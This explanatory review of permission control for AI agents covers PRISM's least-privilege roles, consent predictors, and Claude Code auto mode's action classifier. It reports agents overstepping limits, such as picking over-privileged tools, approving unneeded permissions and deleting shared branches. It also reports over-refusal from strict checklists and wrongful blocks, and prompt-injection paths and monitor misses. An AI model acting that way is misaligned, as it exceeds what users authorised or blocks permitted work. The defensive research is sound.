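Next, PRISM groups the tasks into roles, since an administrator couldn't easily review a separate list for each task. It uses a method called an information bottleneck, which minimises

$$I(Z;X) - \beta\, I(Z;Y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,|m^{(Z)}| + \rho\, |m^{(Z)} \cap \mathcal{H}|\,\big]$$

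where $Z$ is the role, $X$ the record of a run, $Y$ its success, $m^{(Z)}$ the role's tools and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of high-risk tools. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term pushes towards a few broad roles, and the second rewards roles whose tools allow their tasks to succeed. The last term charges for every tool, with a surcharge for high-risk ones. PRISM estimates success with its trained model here, so this step needs no more sandbox runs.

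Changing $\beta$ either adds roles and reduces predicted failures, or does the reverse. PRISM stops at the bend in the curve of predicted failures against number of roles, after which extra roles prevent few failures. The experiments ended with 6.7 roles on average and 9.9 tools per role. Because a role serves many tasks, some tasks get tools that only other tasks in the role need, and these are over-grants by the task-need standard.

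The grouping relies on records of finished runs, but the agent needs its tools before it starts. PRISM therefore trains a router, a text classifier that picks a role from the task description alone. The router chose the intended role 94.6% of the time. When it is unsure, PRISM grants only the tools shared by the two most likely roles and asks the user about the rest.

### Measuring the damage from one compromised tool

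To compare tool sets, Luo and colleagues use the blast radius, the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after taking over one tool. They draw a graph with an arrow from one tool to another if the first tool's output has the right type to serve as the second's input. They also add an arrow if a piece of text from the first, such as a password, often turned up in the second's input during real runs. For a tool set $m$ and an entry point $e$,

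$$BR(m,e) = \frac{|\text{Reach}(e,m) \cap \mathcal{H}|}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

where $\text{Reach}(e,m)$ contains every granted tool that the attacker can get to by following the arrows. High-risk tools are those that write data, send it out or run commands. PRISM searches for the set whose worst entry point gives the smallest blast radius, as long as its predicted success stays above a chosen level.

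In the bug-report role, an attacker who planted instructions in a log could reach only one of the assistant's 21 high-risk tools, the one that creates bug reports. But the measure weights all high-risk tools equally, so a tool that deletes a customer database counts the same as one that posts a comment.

The search produces several candidate sets of tools for an administrator to choose from. One candidate for this role replaced the tool that creates bug reports with one that comments on them. In the removal test, success fell to 8% without the tool that creates reports, which is hard to reconcile with this candidate. The reviewing administrator may have had a looser idea of what counts as filing a bug, but the discrepancy suggests that someone should run each candidate before using it.

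### What the tests found

The evaluation covered 325 tasks and 160 tools from three benchmarks. Of the tasks, 76 came from AgentDojo, 165 from τ-bench (which tests customer-service agents), and 84 from ToolEmu (which tests for risky tool use). The table compares PRISM to full access, to Progent (the rule-based system from the previous section), and to versions of PRISM that each lack one component.

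| System | Task success | Blast radius | Necessity accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 100% | not applicable |
| Progent | 76.3% | 33.8% | not applicable |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 15.9% | 88.7% |
| PRISM using call frequency instead of removal tests | 69.5% | 31.2% | 66.8% |
| PRISM testing random tool sets | 76.9% | 20.1% | 85.2% |
| PRISM clustering tasks without the bottleneck | 77.6% | 22.8% | 88.7% |
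| PRISM without the search against an attacker | 77.8% | 27.3% | 88.7% |

PRISM cut the average number of tools by 78.3%, from 45.7 to 9.9, while the success rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about four tasks in 325. A drop that small could easily be chance ($p=0.21$), though the test doesn't rule out a real one. The removal tests contributed most. Without them, success fell by almost nine points and the blast radius roughly doubled. The search against an attacker hardly affected success but made the grants much safer, which suggests that counting tools is a poor way to measure risk.

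The 88.7% accuracy applies to sets with only one or two tools missing. Accuracy fell to 81.4% on sets that kept 20% to 40% of the tools, which is the more relevant figure because PRISM's roles keep about 22%. Asking the language model which tools were necessary gave 72.1% and 64.9% on the same two kinds of set. This is some evidence that experiments are more accurate than guessing from a description, the approach covered in the previous section, at least with the models in this study.

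PRISM has an advantage on blast radius because it minimises that number and the other methods don't. A fairer comparison used AgentDojo's 486 prompt injection cases. At least one high-risk action went through in 58.2% of cases with full access, 20.5% with Progent and 6.1% with PRISM. Luo and colleagues wrote Progent's policies themselves, so its figure might improve with policies written by someone else. They also don't mention holding any tasks out of PRISM's training, so its results on unfamiliar tasks could be worse.

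### Needs that change with the agent

The experiments used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024. Success varied little between them, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the choice of model hardly matters. But testing four models of the same generation can't show how a much stronger one would perform, and it may find ways around a missing tool that stopped the older models.

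Current models still differ a lot in how well they cope with restrictions. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve coding agents built on mid-2026 models the same 89 tasks, first with free access and then under a strict policy that limited network connections, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents' success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points. The paper found a permitted solution for 82 of the tasks, so the seven impossible ones account for at most 7.9 points of any agent's loss. Any loss beyond that came from tasks that were still possible but that the agent no longer completed. A removal test would therefore find the same access necessary for one agent and unnecessary for another.

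Luo and colleagues' definition of necessity also leaves out cost. The agent built on xAI's Grok 4.5 lost the least success under the policy, so by their definition it barely needed the access it had lost. But it cost 167.3% more per task, so someone paying for it might still consider that access necessary.

Even stronger models still need some tools. *SimuVerity* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 build engineering models in Simulink, a simulation program, on ten tasks it could already do well. When Claude lost the ability to run simulations and check its work, its overall score fell from 78.46 to 7.88.

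An organisation that changes its model should therefore repeat the removal tests. Doing 512 runs one after another takes only about 3.6 hours. Setting up the sandbox is harder, because it has to resemble the real systems and be reset after each run. The organisation can't unsend an email to a customer or try a payment twice, so it needs working copies of its mail and payment systems with realistic data in them.

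Luo and colleagues warn that tools in their sandboxes return a narrower range of results than real ones, which could make a task look easier to complete with few tools. The bug-report example comes from ToolEmu, where, as Davidovich and colleagues note, a language model imitates the tools. If PRISM kept that arrangement, the language model may have invented the cloud copies of the logs that made the terminal unnecessary, and a real company might not have such copies.

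## Predicting what the user would allow

A removal test can show that an agent books domestic flights just as well without the traveller's passport number, but not whether the traveller would mind sharing it. To predict that, a system needs information about the person, such as what they agreed to or refused before. Its over-grants and false denials count as errors under the user-consent standard, not the task-need standard.

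### Two predictors for phones

Researchers first tried to predict users' permission choices on smartphones. In *Follow My Recommendations: A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions* (2016), Liu, Andersen and colleagues tested an assistant that asked Android users a few questions, matched them to a profile of like-minded people, and recommended settings based on that profile. They estimated that an average user may have 100 or more permissions to configure, so good recommendations could save a lot of work. The 72 participants adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. When daily notices then encouraged them to review their settings, they changed only 5.1% of the ones they had adopted. The recommendations probably suited most participants, although some people will accept whatever their phone suggests.

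Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, criticised this approach for fixing each setting once, even though people's answers also depend on what they are doing at the time. They had 131 people use modified Android phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone described a request an app had just made and asked whether the participant would have allowed it. Participants would have refused 60% of the 4,224 requests. Android's newest method at the time, asking when an app first requests a permission and reusing the answer, would have matched about 84% of their answers.

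The researchers' classifier based its predictions on the circumstances of each request (such as whether the app was visible), other people's answers, and the owner's earlier answers. Its median accuracy for a new owner rose from 66.6% with no answers to 96.8% after 12. The classifier also gave each prediction a confidence level. In one test, about 90% of its predictions were high-confidence, and 96.2% of these were right, compared with 72% of the rest.

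Some owners were much easier to predict than others. Just over half allowed or refused nearly everything, and the classifier could predict their decisions almost perfectly after six answers. The others decided case by case. Before they had answered anything, the classifier predicted their decisions correctly 56.2% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

The phone study covered only ten types of permission, and more than half of its questions were about one of them, access to Wi-Fi information. An AI agent may come across kinds of data that nobody listed in advance, which makes it harder to predict what the user would allow.

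### Training an imaginary assistant

The main evidence for agents comes from the survey of 205 people by Wu and colleagues, who recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and excluded two for invalid answers. Participants read written scenarios, or vignettes, on a website built for the study and trained a futuristic personal assistant by telling it which of their data it could share.

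A language model wrote the requests for the assistant, and three researchers removed duplicates and grouped similar types of data. They ended up with 65 requests, 21 tools and 142 types of data. The requests covered eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart home, travel, shopping, work and productivity, social life, and finance. Each participant answered five questions about which tools and data a request needed, and 20 about whether the assistant could share particular data. In five of the 20, the assistant asked for unnecessary data as well as the data it needed.

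To make participants as careful as they would be with a real assistant, Wu and colleagues asked about privacy attitudes first and warned in every permission question that the assistant or its tools might collect the wrong data. This may have made people more careful than they usually are.

Participants could choose among four answers:

- yes, always share
- yes, but ask me next time
- no, but ask me next time
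- no, never share

Only "always" and "never" give the assistant a rule to follow. When the task needed the data, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7% of the time. The remaining 55.5% of the time, they wanted the assistant to ask again. They chose "always" most often for entertainment (55.6%) and least often for finance (22.2%). They also chose "never" most often for finance (16.9%).

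### Learning from the user and from similar users

Wu and colleagues built their predictor from two parts. The first uses collaborative filtering, the technique online shops use to recommend products based on what similar customers bought. The participants' answers form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each type of data in each context. A filled cell records whether the participant allowed or refused the request, and many cells are empty. If Ana and Ben agree on nearly everything they both answered, and Ben refused to give a shopping tool his card details, Ana would probably refuse too.

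The version in this study, called LightGCN, represents each participant $u$ and each request $r$ by a list of numbers, $\mathbf{e}_u$ and $\mathbf{e}_r$. It repeatedly averages each participant's numbers with those of the requests they answered, and each request's numbers with those of the people who answered it. People with similar answers therefore end up with similar numbers. The score for a request is then

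$$s(u,r) = \mathbf{e}_u \cdot \mathbf{e}_r = \sum_j e_{u,j}\, e_{r,j}$$

A high score means the participant is likely to allow the request. The predictor predicts "allow" above a cut-off and "deny" below it. The researchers chose the cut-off that made the two error rates equal. The further a score is from the cut-off, the more confident the prediction. Collaborative filtering can't predict anything about a type of data that nobody in the table has been asked about.

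The second part is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which can handle new types of data because it reads their names. Its prompt describes the participant's age range, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy. It also lists the participant's past decisions, each with the request, the tool, the type of data and the answer. As in Noyan's prompt for Haiku, these examples replace training. The model outputs "allow" or "deny" and a confidence score, although a language model's stated confidence isn't necessarily reliable.

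Wu and colleagues combined the two parts by adding collaborative filtering's predictions to the language model's prompt, in the same format as past decisions. They used only the confident predictions, which covered 35.0% of requests, because adding the others made the results worse. The language model almost always followed correct predictions and usually followed incorrect ones.

### What 85.1% accuracy amounts to

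The test used 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, who answered "always" 5,244 times and "never" 2,319 times. The researchers split the answered questions into five parts and predicted the answers in each part from those in the other four.

| Predictor | Accuracy on all decisions | Accuracy above a strict threshold | Coverage at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
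| Language model with past decisions | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Both together | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

When the combined predictor decided every request, it wrongly granted 15.2% of those that participants had refused, or about 352 of 2,319. It wrongly denied 14.8% of those they had allowed, or about 776 of 5,244. About 7% of its grants were wrong, compared with about 28% of its denials. A system that acted on every denial without asking would often block something the user was willing to share.

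The combined predictor reached 94.4% accuracy when it acted only on confidence scores above 0.91. At that threshold it decided about 1,960 requests, got about 110 of them wrong, and left about 5,600 to the participants. The average participant in the test had made 42 decisions. The assistant would have asked about 31 of these and handled the other 11, far below the phone classifier's 90%.

Collaborative filtering alone was slightly more accurate at its own strict threshold and covered slightly more requests. Across all decisions, adding it to the language model raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, about as much as the results varied from one part of the test to another. The better reason to combine them is that the combination can handle new types of data.

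The survey also suited collaborative filtering unusually well. Everyone in a group of participants got the same requests, so the predictor could probably use dozens of other people's answers to the request it had to predict. A real user's request, such as asking an agent to send something to their accountant, may not match anyone else's.

Wu and colleagues also varied how much of a participant's history the combined predictor could see:

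| Past requests in the history | Accuracy | Refusals wrongly granted | Permissions wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

With no history, the predictor was less accurate than a program that allowed everything. That program would be right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers were permissions. But it would grant all 2,319 requests that participants refused, while the predictor would grant about 710 of them. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because, like F1, it counts wrong grants and wrong refusals equally, and most of the answers were "always".

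Giving the predictor one to four of a user's past requests raised its accuracy by 10.8 points. Each request can involve several pieces of data, so this may mean a dozen or so answers from the user. Most of the early improvement came from fewer false denials. The predictor still granted a quarter of what participants had refused, and this error shrank slowly as the history grew. New users would therefore find the assistant less obstructive well before it became good at respecting their refusals.

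The history and the test answers also came from the same survey, which took about 18 minutes. The results show that people answer consistently within one sitting, but not that their answers predict what they would want months later, after changing jobs or having a dispute with their bank.

### The answers that the test left out

The test kept only "always" and "never" answers and dropped "ask me next time", which made up more than half of the answers about necessary data. It also dropped participants who gave firm answers for fewer than five requests, and these may be the people who most wanted the assistant to ask them. The 85.1% therefore measures how well the predictor guesses a rule when the user already has one.

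A real assistant wouldn't know which requests those were. In the travel scenarios where the assistant fetched documents such as passport scans from online storage, participants answered "yes, but ask me next time" in 56.3% of cases and "always" in only 17.8%. An assistant that predicted "allow" and sent the scan would match the "yes" but ignore the user's wish to decide again next time.

A confidence threshold could solve this if the predictor gave low scores to the requests that people want to decide for themselves, because the assistant would then ask about them. Wu and colleagues didn't report a test of this, and it isn't obvious that the scores would behave that way. If someone always allows a passport scan but wants to be asked each time, their answer is easy to predict, so the predictor might give the request a high score and the assistant wouldn't ask.

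On the other hand, people may ask for more control in a survey than they would want in practice. Participants who answer "ask me next time" in a 20-question survey never have to deal with the later prompts. Some of them would probably switch to "always" after a week of real prompts.

### Who gets the wrong predictions

The predictor was right about every decision for 12.7% of participants, and more than 90% accurate for 35.4% of them. Its average accuracy was 69.7% for the least predictable fifth of participants and 97.6% for the most predictable fifth. It never granted a request that the participant had refused for 37.2% of participants, but for just over half, it granted more than one in ten of the requests they had refused.

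The more and less predictable participants didn't differ significantly in their trust in AI or their concern about privacy. The less predictable ones had a shorter history on average (9.4 past requests versus 11.7), and their willingness to share tended to vary more between domains. For one participant, the predictor was right only 49.0% of the time. This person usually shared smart home, travel and health data but refused to share social, financial and shopping data. That policy is sensible, but the predictor apparently applied the person's habits in one group of domains to the other. As in the phone study, people who draw distinctions between requests are the hardest to predict, and they may also care the most about the predictions being right.

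Differences between domains were smaller. Accuracy was highest for work and productivity (87.4%) and lowest for finance (81.5%) and smart home (80.1%). In finance, the predictor wrongly denied 28.3% of what participants had allowed. In social life, it wrongly allowed 23.3% of what they had refused, the highest rate of any domain. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the domain being less sensitive, but its tools included text messages and the dating app Tinder, and many people would be more upset to have those exposed than their tax filing status.

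The type of data mattered much more. The predictor was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, which nearly everyone was willing to share. For payment details, its accuracy was 59.1%, and it wrongly denied 87.5% of the requests that participants had allowed. It also wrongly denied 72.2% of allowed requests for personal identification numbers and 66.7% of those for driving licence numbers.

These last figures may rest on very few answers. The test averaged about 53 decisions for each of the 142 types of data. Both payment figures would fit a sample as small as 22 decisions, in which participants allowed eight requests and the predictor denied seven of those eight. The general pattern is more trustworthy because it appears across several kinds of sensitive data and has a plausible explanation. People disagree about these kinds of data, so other people's answers don't help much in predicting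 what a user would allow.

### The argument for automating consent

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents need a system that makes permission decisions for their users. Their argument has four premises:

1. An agent finds out what data it needs while it works, so the user can't approve everything in advance.
2. It needs so many pieces of data that asking about each one would tire the user and defeat the purpose of delegating the task.
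3. People's decisions are consistent, and similar enough to other people's, for a program to predict them.
4. A predictor can learn a person's preferences from a few past decisions and leave the uncertain cases to that person.

The arguments against approving everything in advance and against constant prompts seem right, but they only show that agents should ask less often. Predicting what the user would allow is one way to achieve that. Another is to stop agents from requesting unnecessary data, which wouldn't require guessing what the user wants.

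The more accurate predictions have to be, the fewer decisions they spare users. At 94.4% accuracy, participants would still have decided about three-quarters of the requests themselves. If the predictor handled every request, the assistant would make around six wrong decisions for the average participant in the test. Wu and colleagues describe the predictor as a proof of concept and expect it to improve as users build up a longer history and more people contribute answers. The trend in their results supports this, although each extra batch of history helped less than the previous one.

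The claim about consistency holds best where little is at stake. In entertainment and smart home scenarios, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything. In shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did. The study also measured how much participants disagreed with each other about each type of data. If a share $p$ of them allow a request and the rest refuse it, the standard deviation of their answers is

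$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which has a maximum of 0.5 when they split evenly. For account credentials it was 0.498, which corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45. For music listening history it was 0.125, which means that around 98% gave the same answer. Other people's choices are therefore a good guide to whether someone will share their playlists and almost no guide to whether they will share their passwords.

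Wu and colleagues suggest setting stricter thresholds for particular users or domains and leaving the most disputed types of data out of the predictions. These changes would prevent many of the worst errors, but the assistant would do less on its own. It would handle things like playlists and fitness goals and ask the user about the rest.

*Automating privacy decisions* (2023) concludes that fully automated privacy decisions almost always conflict with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, under which consent requires an active and affirmative step by the user. A user who selects "always share" for a calendar has arguably taken that step for the calendar, but it is much harder to argue that the user has also consented to share a medical record because people with similar calendars did.

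In a company, the user's consent may not be enough. Brian Sathianathan, chief technology officer of the software firm Iterate.ai, says in Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* that regulated firms must put compliance requirements ahead of learned preferences. For example, an employee may be willing to send a patient's file to a scheduling tool, but the privacy at stake is the patient's.

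### When people agree to too much

The conclusion follows from the four premises only if we add a fifth, that a system should grant whatever the user would allow. This premise conflicts with least privilege, because people allow a lot that their tasks don't need. Only 3.0% of participants in the survey never shared unnecessary data. A predictor that perfectly matched the other participants' decisions would score 100% when judged by what users allow, but it would still grant access that their tasks don't need.

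In the survey, participants who mistook unnecessary data for necessary usually shared it (78.2% of the time). Many of them asked the assistant to check next time, but among the firm answers that the predictor learns from, "always" was more common than "never" (30.2% against 9.5%). When participants recognised that the task didn't need the data, 41.4% answered "never" and 16.6% "always". Their consent depended heavily on whether they thought the data was necessary, and an agent or a dishonest tool can influence that belief. The predictor would learn the "always" without learning that it came from a mistake.

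Other studies suggest that people's approvals are easy to sway. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message, such as a reply to their mother's question about work, and then showed them an agent's version that gave away sensitive information. Of the participants, 48.0% preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. If people had sent the versions they strictly preferred, the rate of harmful disclosure would have risen from 15.7% to 38.4%. Counting those who liked both, it could have reached 55.0%. The participants judged what was harmful, but only after they had chosen, when the survey first drew their attention to privacy. Some had therefore approved disclosures that they considered harmful once they thought about them. The study doesn't measure how often agents write such drafts, because the researchers deliberately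 picked ones that leaked.

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, found a similar problem with phone apps. They collected 14,682 permission decisions from 307 people in Britain and the United States, who each also wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences. Participants refused only 55% of the clearly unjustified requests, such as those for data that had nothing to do with what the app was doing. When GPT-4o made the decisions using their statements, it refused 86.5% of these requests.

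The personal statements raised agreement with users only modestly, from 66.5% to 70.4% for GPT-4o and from 67.4% to 69.9% for a model from Mistral. Personalisation greatly improved agreement for some users but reduced it for others, often because those users' statements contradicted their decisions. The statements also made Mistral's model less safe on the unjustified requests, where the share of decisions in which it allowed something the user had refused rose from 4.4% to 8.8%. Groschupp and colleagues conclude that following stated preferences strictly can make a system less safe, since users tend to allow too much.

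The researchers also showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions along with its reasons. When participants had disagreed with the model about whether to allow a request, they now sided with it 49% of the time. They changed their minds more often when the model had refused something they had allowed (60%) than when it had allowed something they had refused (27%). The researchers acknowledge that some participants may just have found the explanation persuasive. But if reading the model's reasons can reverse so many decisions, the original choices were weak evidence of what people wanted, and a predictor trained on such choices would treat them as correct answers.

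Wu and colleagues acknowledge that over-sharing is common, but they found that participants were mostly careful with sensitive data. Participants withheld social security numbers 46.3% of the time, even when the task needed them, and much of the over-sharing involved harmless data, such as the name of a Slack workspace. They also became warier when the assistant mistakenly asked for unnecessary data. The share who chose "never" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%, and the share who never chose "always" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%. The second increase may be partly due to the study's design, because participants saw only five questions with unnecessary data and 15 without it, so they had fewer chances to choose "always" when the data was unnecessary.

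They also reply that the assistant should act only on confident predictions, and that users should be able to correct it and revoke permissions. Corrections are useful, but revoking a permission doesn't retrieve data that a tool has already received. Users also can't correct an excessive permission they never notice.

A higher threshold helps even less with over-sharing. The confidence score measures how sure the predictor is that the user will agree, so even a strict threshold lets through needless permissions that nearly everyone accepts. For example, participants shared the Slack workspace name in 88.9% of the cases where the task didn't need it, so a good predictor of consent would be very confident about that permission and grant it at almost any threshold.

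A system could instead grant a permission only if the task needs it *and* the user would allow it. Wu and colleagues' predictor would help decide whether the user would allow it, which sandbox testing can't determine. Requiring both conditions would cause more false denials, since either predictor could block a permission by mistake. For payment details, Wu and colleagues' predictor already blocks most of what users would allow.

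## Judging each action as the agent works

Predicting permissions can't stop an agent with permission to comment on issue 745 from posting a password there, so a system also has to check the comment itself. For example, a separate model, called a classifier here, can read each action just before it runs and then allow it, block it or ask a person.

A classifier has more information than a predictor that chooses a set of permissions before work begins. When an agent repairing a build tries to query the database, the classifier can read the query and everything the user has said so far. But it has to decide far more often, perhaps hundreds of times in a long session. If it wrongly allows a command, the command runs at once because the agent already has permission to run it, whereas a permission wrongly included in a predicted set does harm only if the agent later misuses it.

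### Agents as judges of their own requests

Letting the working agent decide would be simpler, since it already knows the task. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how well this works on Android phones. The researchers chose 67 tasks in five apps, such as setting an alarm, and showed a permission pop-up at the third step. There were four kinds of pop-up: some asked for something the task needed, such as notifications for the alarm; some offered a minor convenience; some had little to do with the task; and some asked for something sensitive for an inessential feature, such as the microphone so that the user could stop the alarm by voice. Four models each faced every task with every kind of pop-up, for 1,072 trials in all.

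The right response to the last three kinds was to refuse or leave the decision to the user. Three outside experts checked the labels without seeing the models' answers, and a majority agreed with them in every such case. The table shows how often each agent tapped "Allow", first with its ordinary instructions and then with a checklist requiring it to deny anything not strictly necessary.

| Model | Needed, ordinary instructions | Unneeded, ordinary instructions | Needed, checklist | Unneeded, checklist |
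|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

By the task-need standard, the checklist almost eliminated over-grants but caused a great many false denials. A milder instruction, to ask whether the current task required the permission, worked well for Gemini, which then allowed 94.0% of the needed permissions and 22.7% of the unneeded ones. With the same instruction, GPT-5 allowed only 34.9% of the needed ones.

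The agents' answers also depended on which app they were working in, which should have been irrelevant. In one experiment, the phone's calendar app asked for access to the user's contacts to share playlists, an odd request from a calendar. The agents allowed it in 6 of 41 trials while working in a music app, but in 43 of 56 while working in the calendar. They seem to have approved requests that looked like part of the job without checking whether the job needed them. The study used a single agent framework and artificial pop-ups, so the exact rates may not carry over to other agents. Its suggestion that a separate component should approve permissions is untested.

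Agents also overreach when choosing tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* introduced a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, on which six of 11 agents chose over-privileged tools in more than 30% of cases. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three with low privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six can do the job alone. The agent has up to five turns, and the researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

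The 30% figure comes from tests in which the low-privilege tools fail at first. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), a follow-up on the same scenarios, explains that the first call to each of these tools returns a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. A second call succeeds, so an agent could have finished by retrying. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 scenarios. It used one after trying a single low-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

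Qwen3-8B, a small open model, overreached in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in fewer than 10%. Most models overreached most often with tools that gave them administrator rights or skipped a safety check. Even an agent that rarely overreaches is a poor judge of its own requests if an attacker has misled it, because the planted text that prompted a request can also lead the agent to approve it.

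### How Claude Code's auto mode checks an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for approval before each command or edit unless the user told it not to. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most approvals from the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from August 14, and an October update extended the planned change to most Claude apps.

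Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the programmer can review and undo them with version control. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Users can also exempt particular commands, but auto mode suspends exemptions broad enough to let the agent run any code.

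In the version Anthropic described at launch, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in two stages. The first stage answered yes or no in a single token and had instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flagged an action, the second stage reread the same material and reasoned step by step before deciding. Anthropic didn't describe a numerical confidence score at either stage. The instruction made the first stage cautious, where other systems would use a threshold.

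The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, because an agent could argue that the user had "implicitly approved" something. It also removes what the tools return, because an attacker's text would arrive there. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. When the classifier read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

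This comparison is the most direct evidence for keeping the judge apart from the agent. The two read different material and follow different instructions, but they may run on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the mode worked at launch with agents running on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, so Sonnet 4.6 could be judging commands written by another copy of the same model.

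The classifier doesn't see tool results, so if the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the ID from a query or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier extra facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. A separate program scans the tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent when it finds something suspicious.

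An agent can delegate work to other agents, called subagents. The main agent's instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, so everything the subagent does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task against the user's request when the main agent delegates it, while that request is still available.

### What counts as the user's consent

Auto mode treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository), and the agent issued a command to delete branches it found on the shared server. Auto mode would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

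Anthropic's current documentation divides forbidden actions into two groups. The user can authorise actions in the first group by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push (overwriting the shared history of a project), but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Nothing the user says in the conversation can authorise actions in the second group, which by default contains only sending sensitive data outside the trusted environment.

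*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses similar rules to judge agents after they have acted. A reply such as "go ahead" covers what the agent has just proposed, from that point on. An enthusiastic question, silence, or an earlier approval for different work doesn't count as authorisation.

This is a stricter user-consent standard than the one in Wu and colleagues' survey. Their predictor estimated what a person would say if asked, whereas auto mode checks what the person has actually said, so it can block an action that the user would have approved.

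When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method, not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running where nobody can answer, it stops. Users can also review blocked actions and tell the agent to retry one.

### Seventeen per cent of 52

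Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real work. The second was 52 real cases in which the agent overreached, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go.

| | Safe actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions wrongly allowed (52 real cases) | Data leaks wrongly allowed (1,000 artificial cases) |
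|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 wrongful blocks per 10,000 safe actions, but lets through about five more of the 52 overreaching ones. Nine misses in 52 is a rate of 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 also include only actions that somebody noticed, and unnoticed ones may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

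In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

Even a 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks adds up. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a session with 200 safe actions is

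$$1-(1-0.004)^{200} \approx 0.55$$

Most blocks could also be mistakes if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would correctly block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 safe ones. So it's important that the agent can carry on after a block, since stopping to ask the user each time would bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove.

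### Ambiguous requests and deliberate attacks

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on much harder cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for software operations work in which the goal was clear but the user hadn't specified exactly what the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that should have been blocked (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

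Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it judged, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocking 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Project edits are exempt on the assumption that they do little damage, which can be wrong when the project contains files that control other systems.

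Ji and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. They describe the 17% as a rate for production traffic, but it comes from the 52 selected cases. Neither number measures how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. Both tests suggest that auto mode has trouble judging how far a loosely worded request extends. The independent test dates from April, and the classifier has changed since then.

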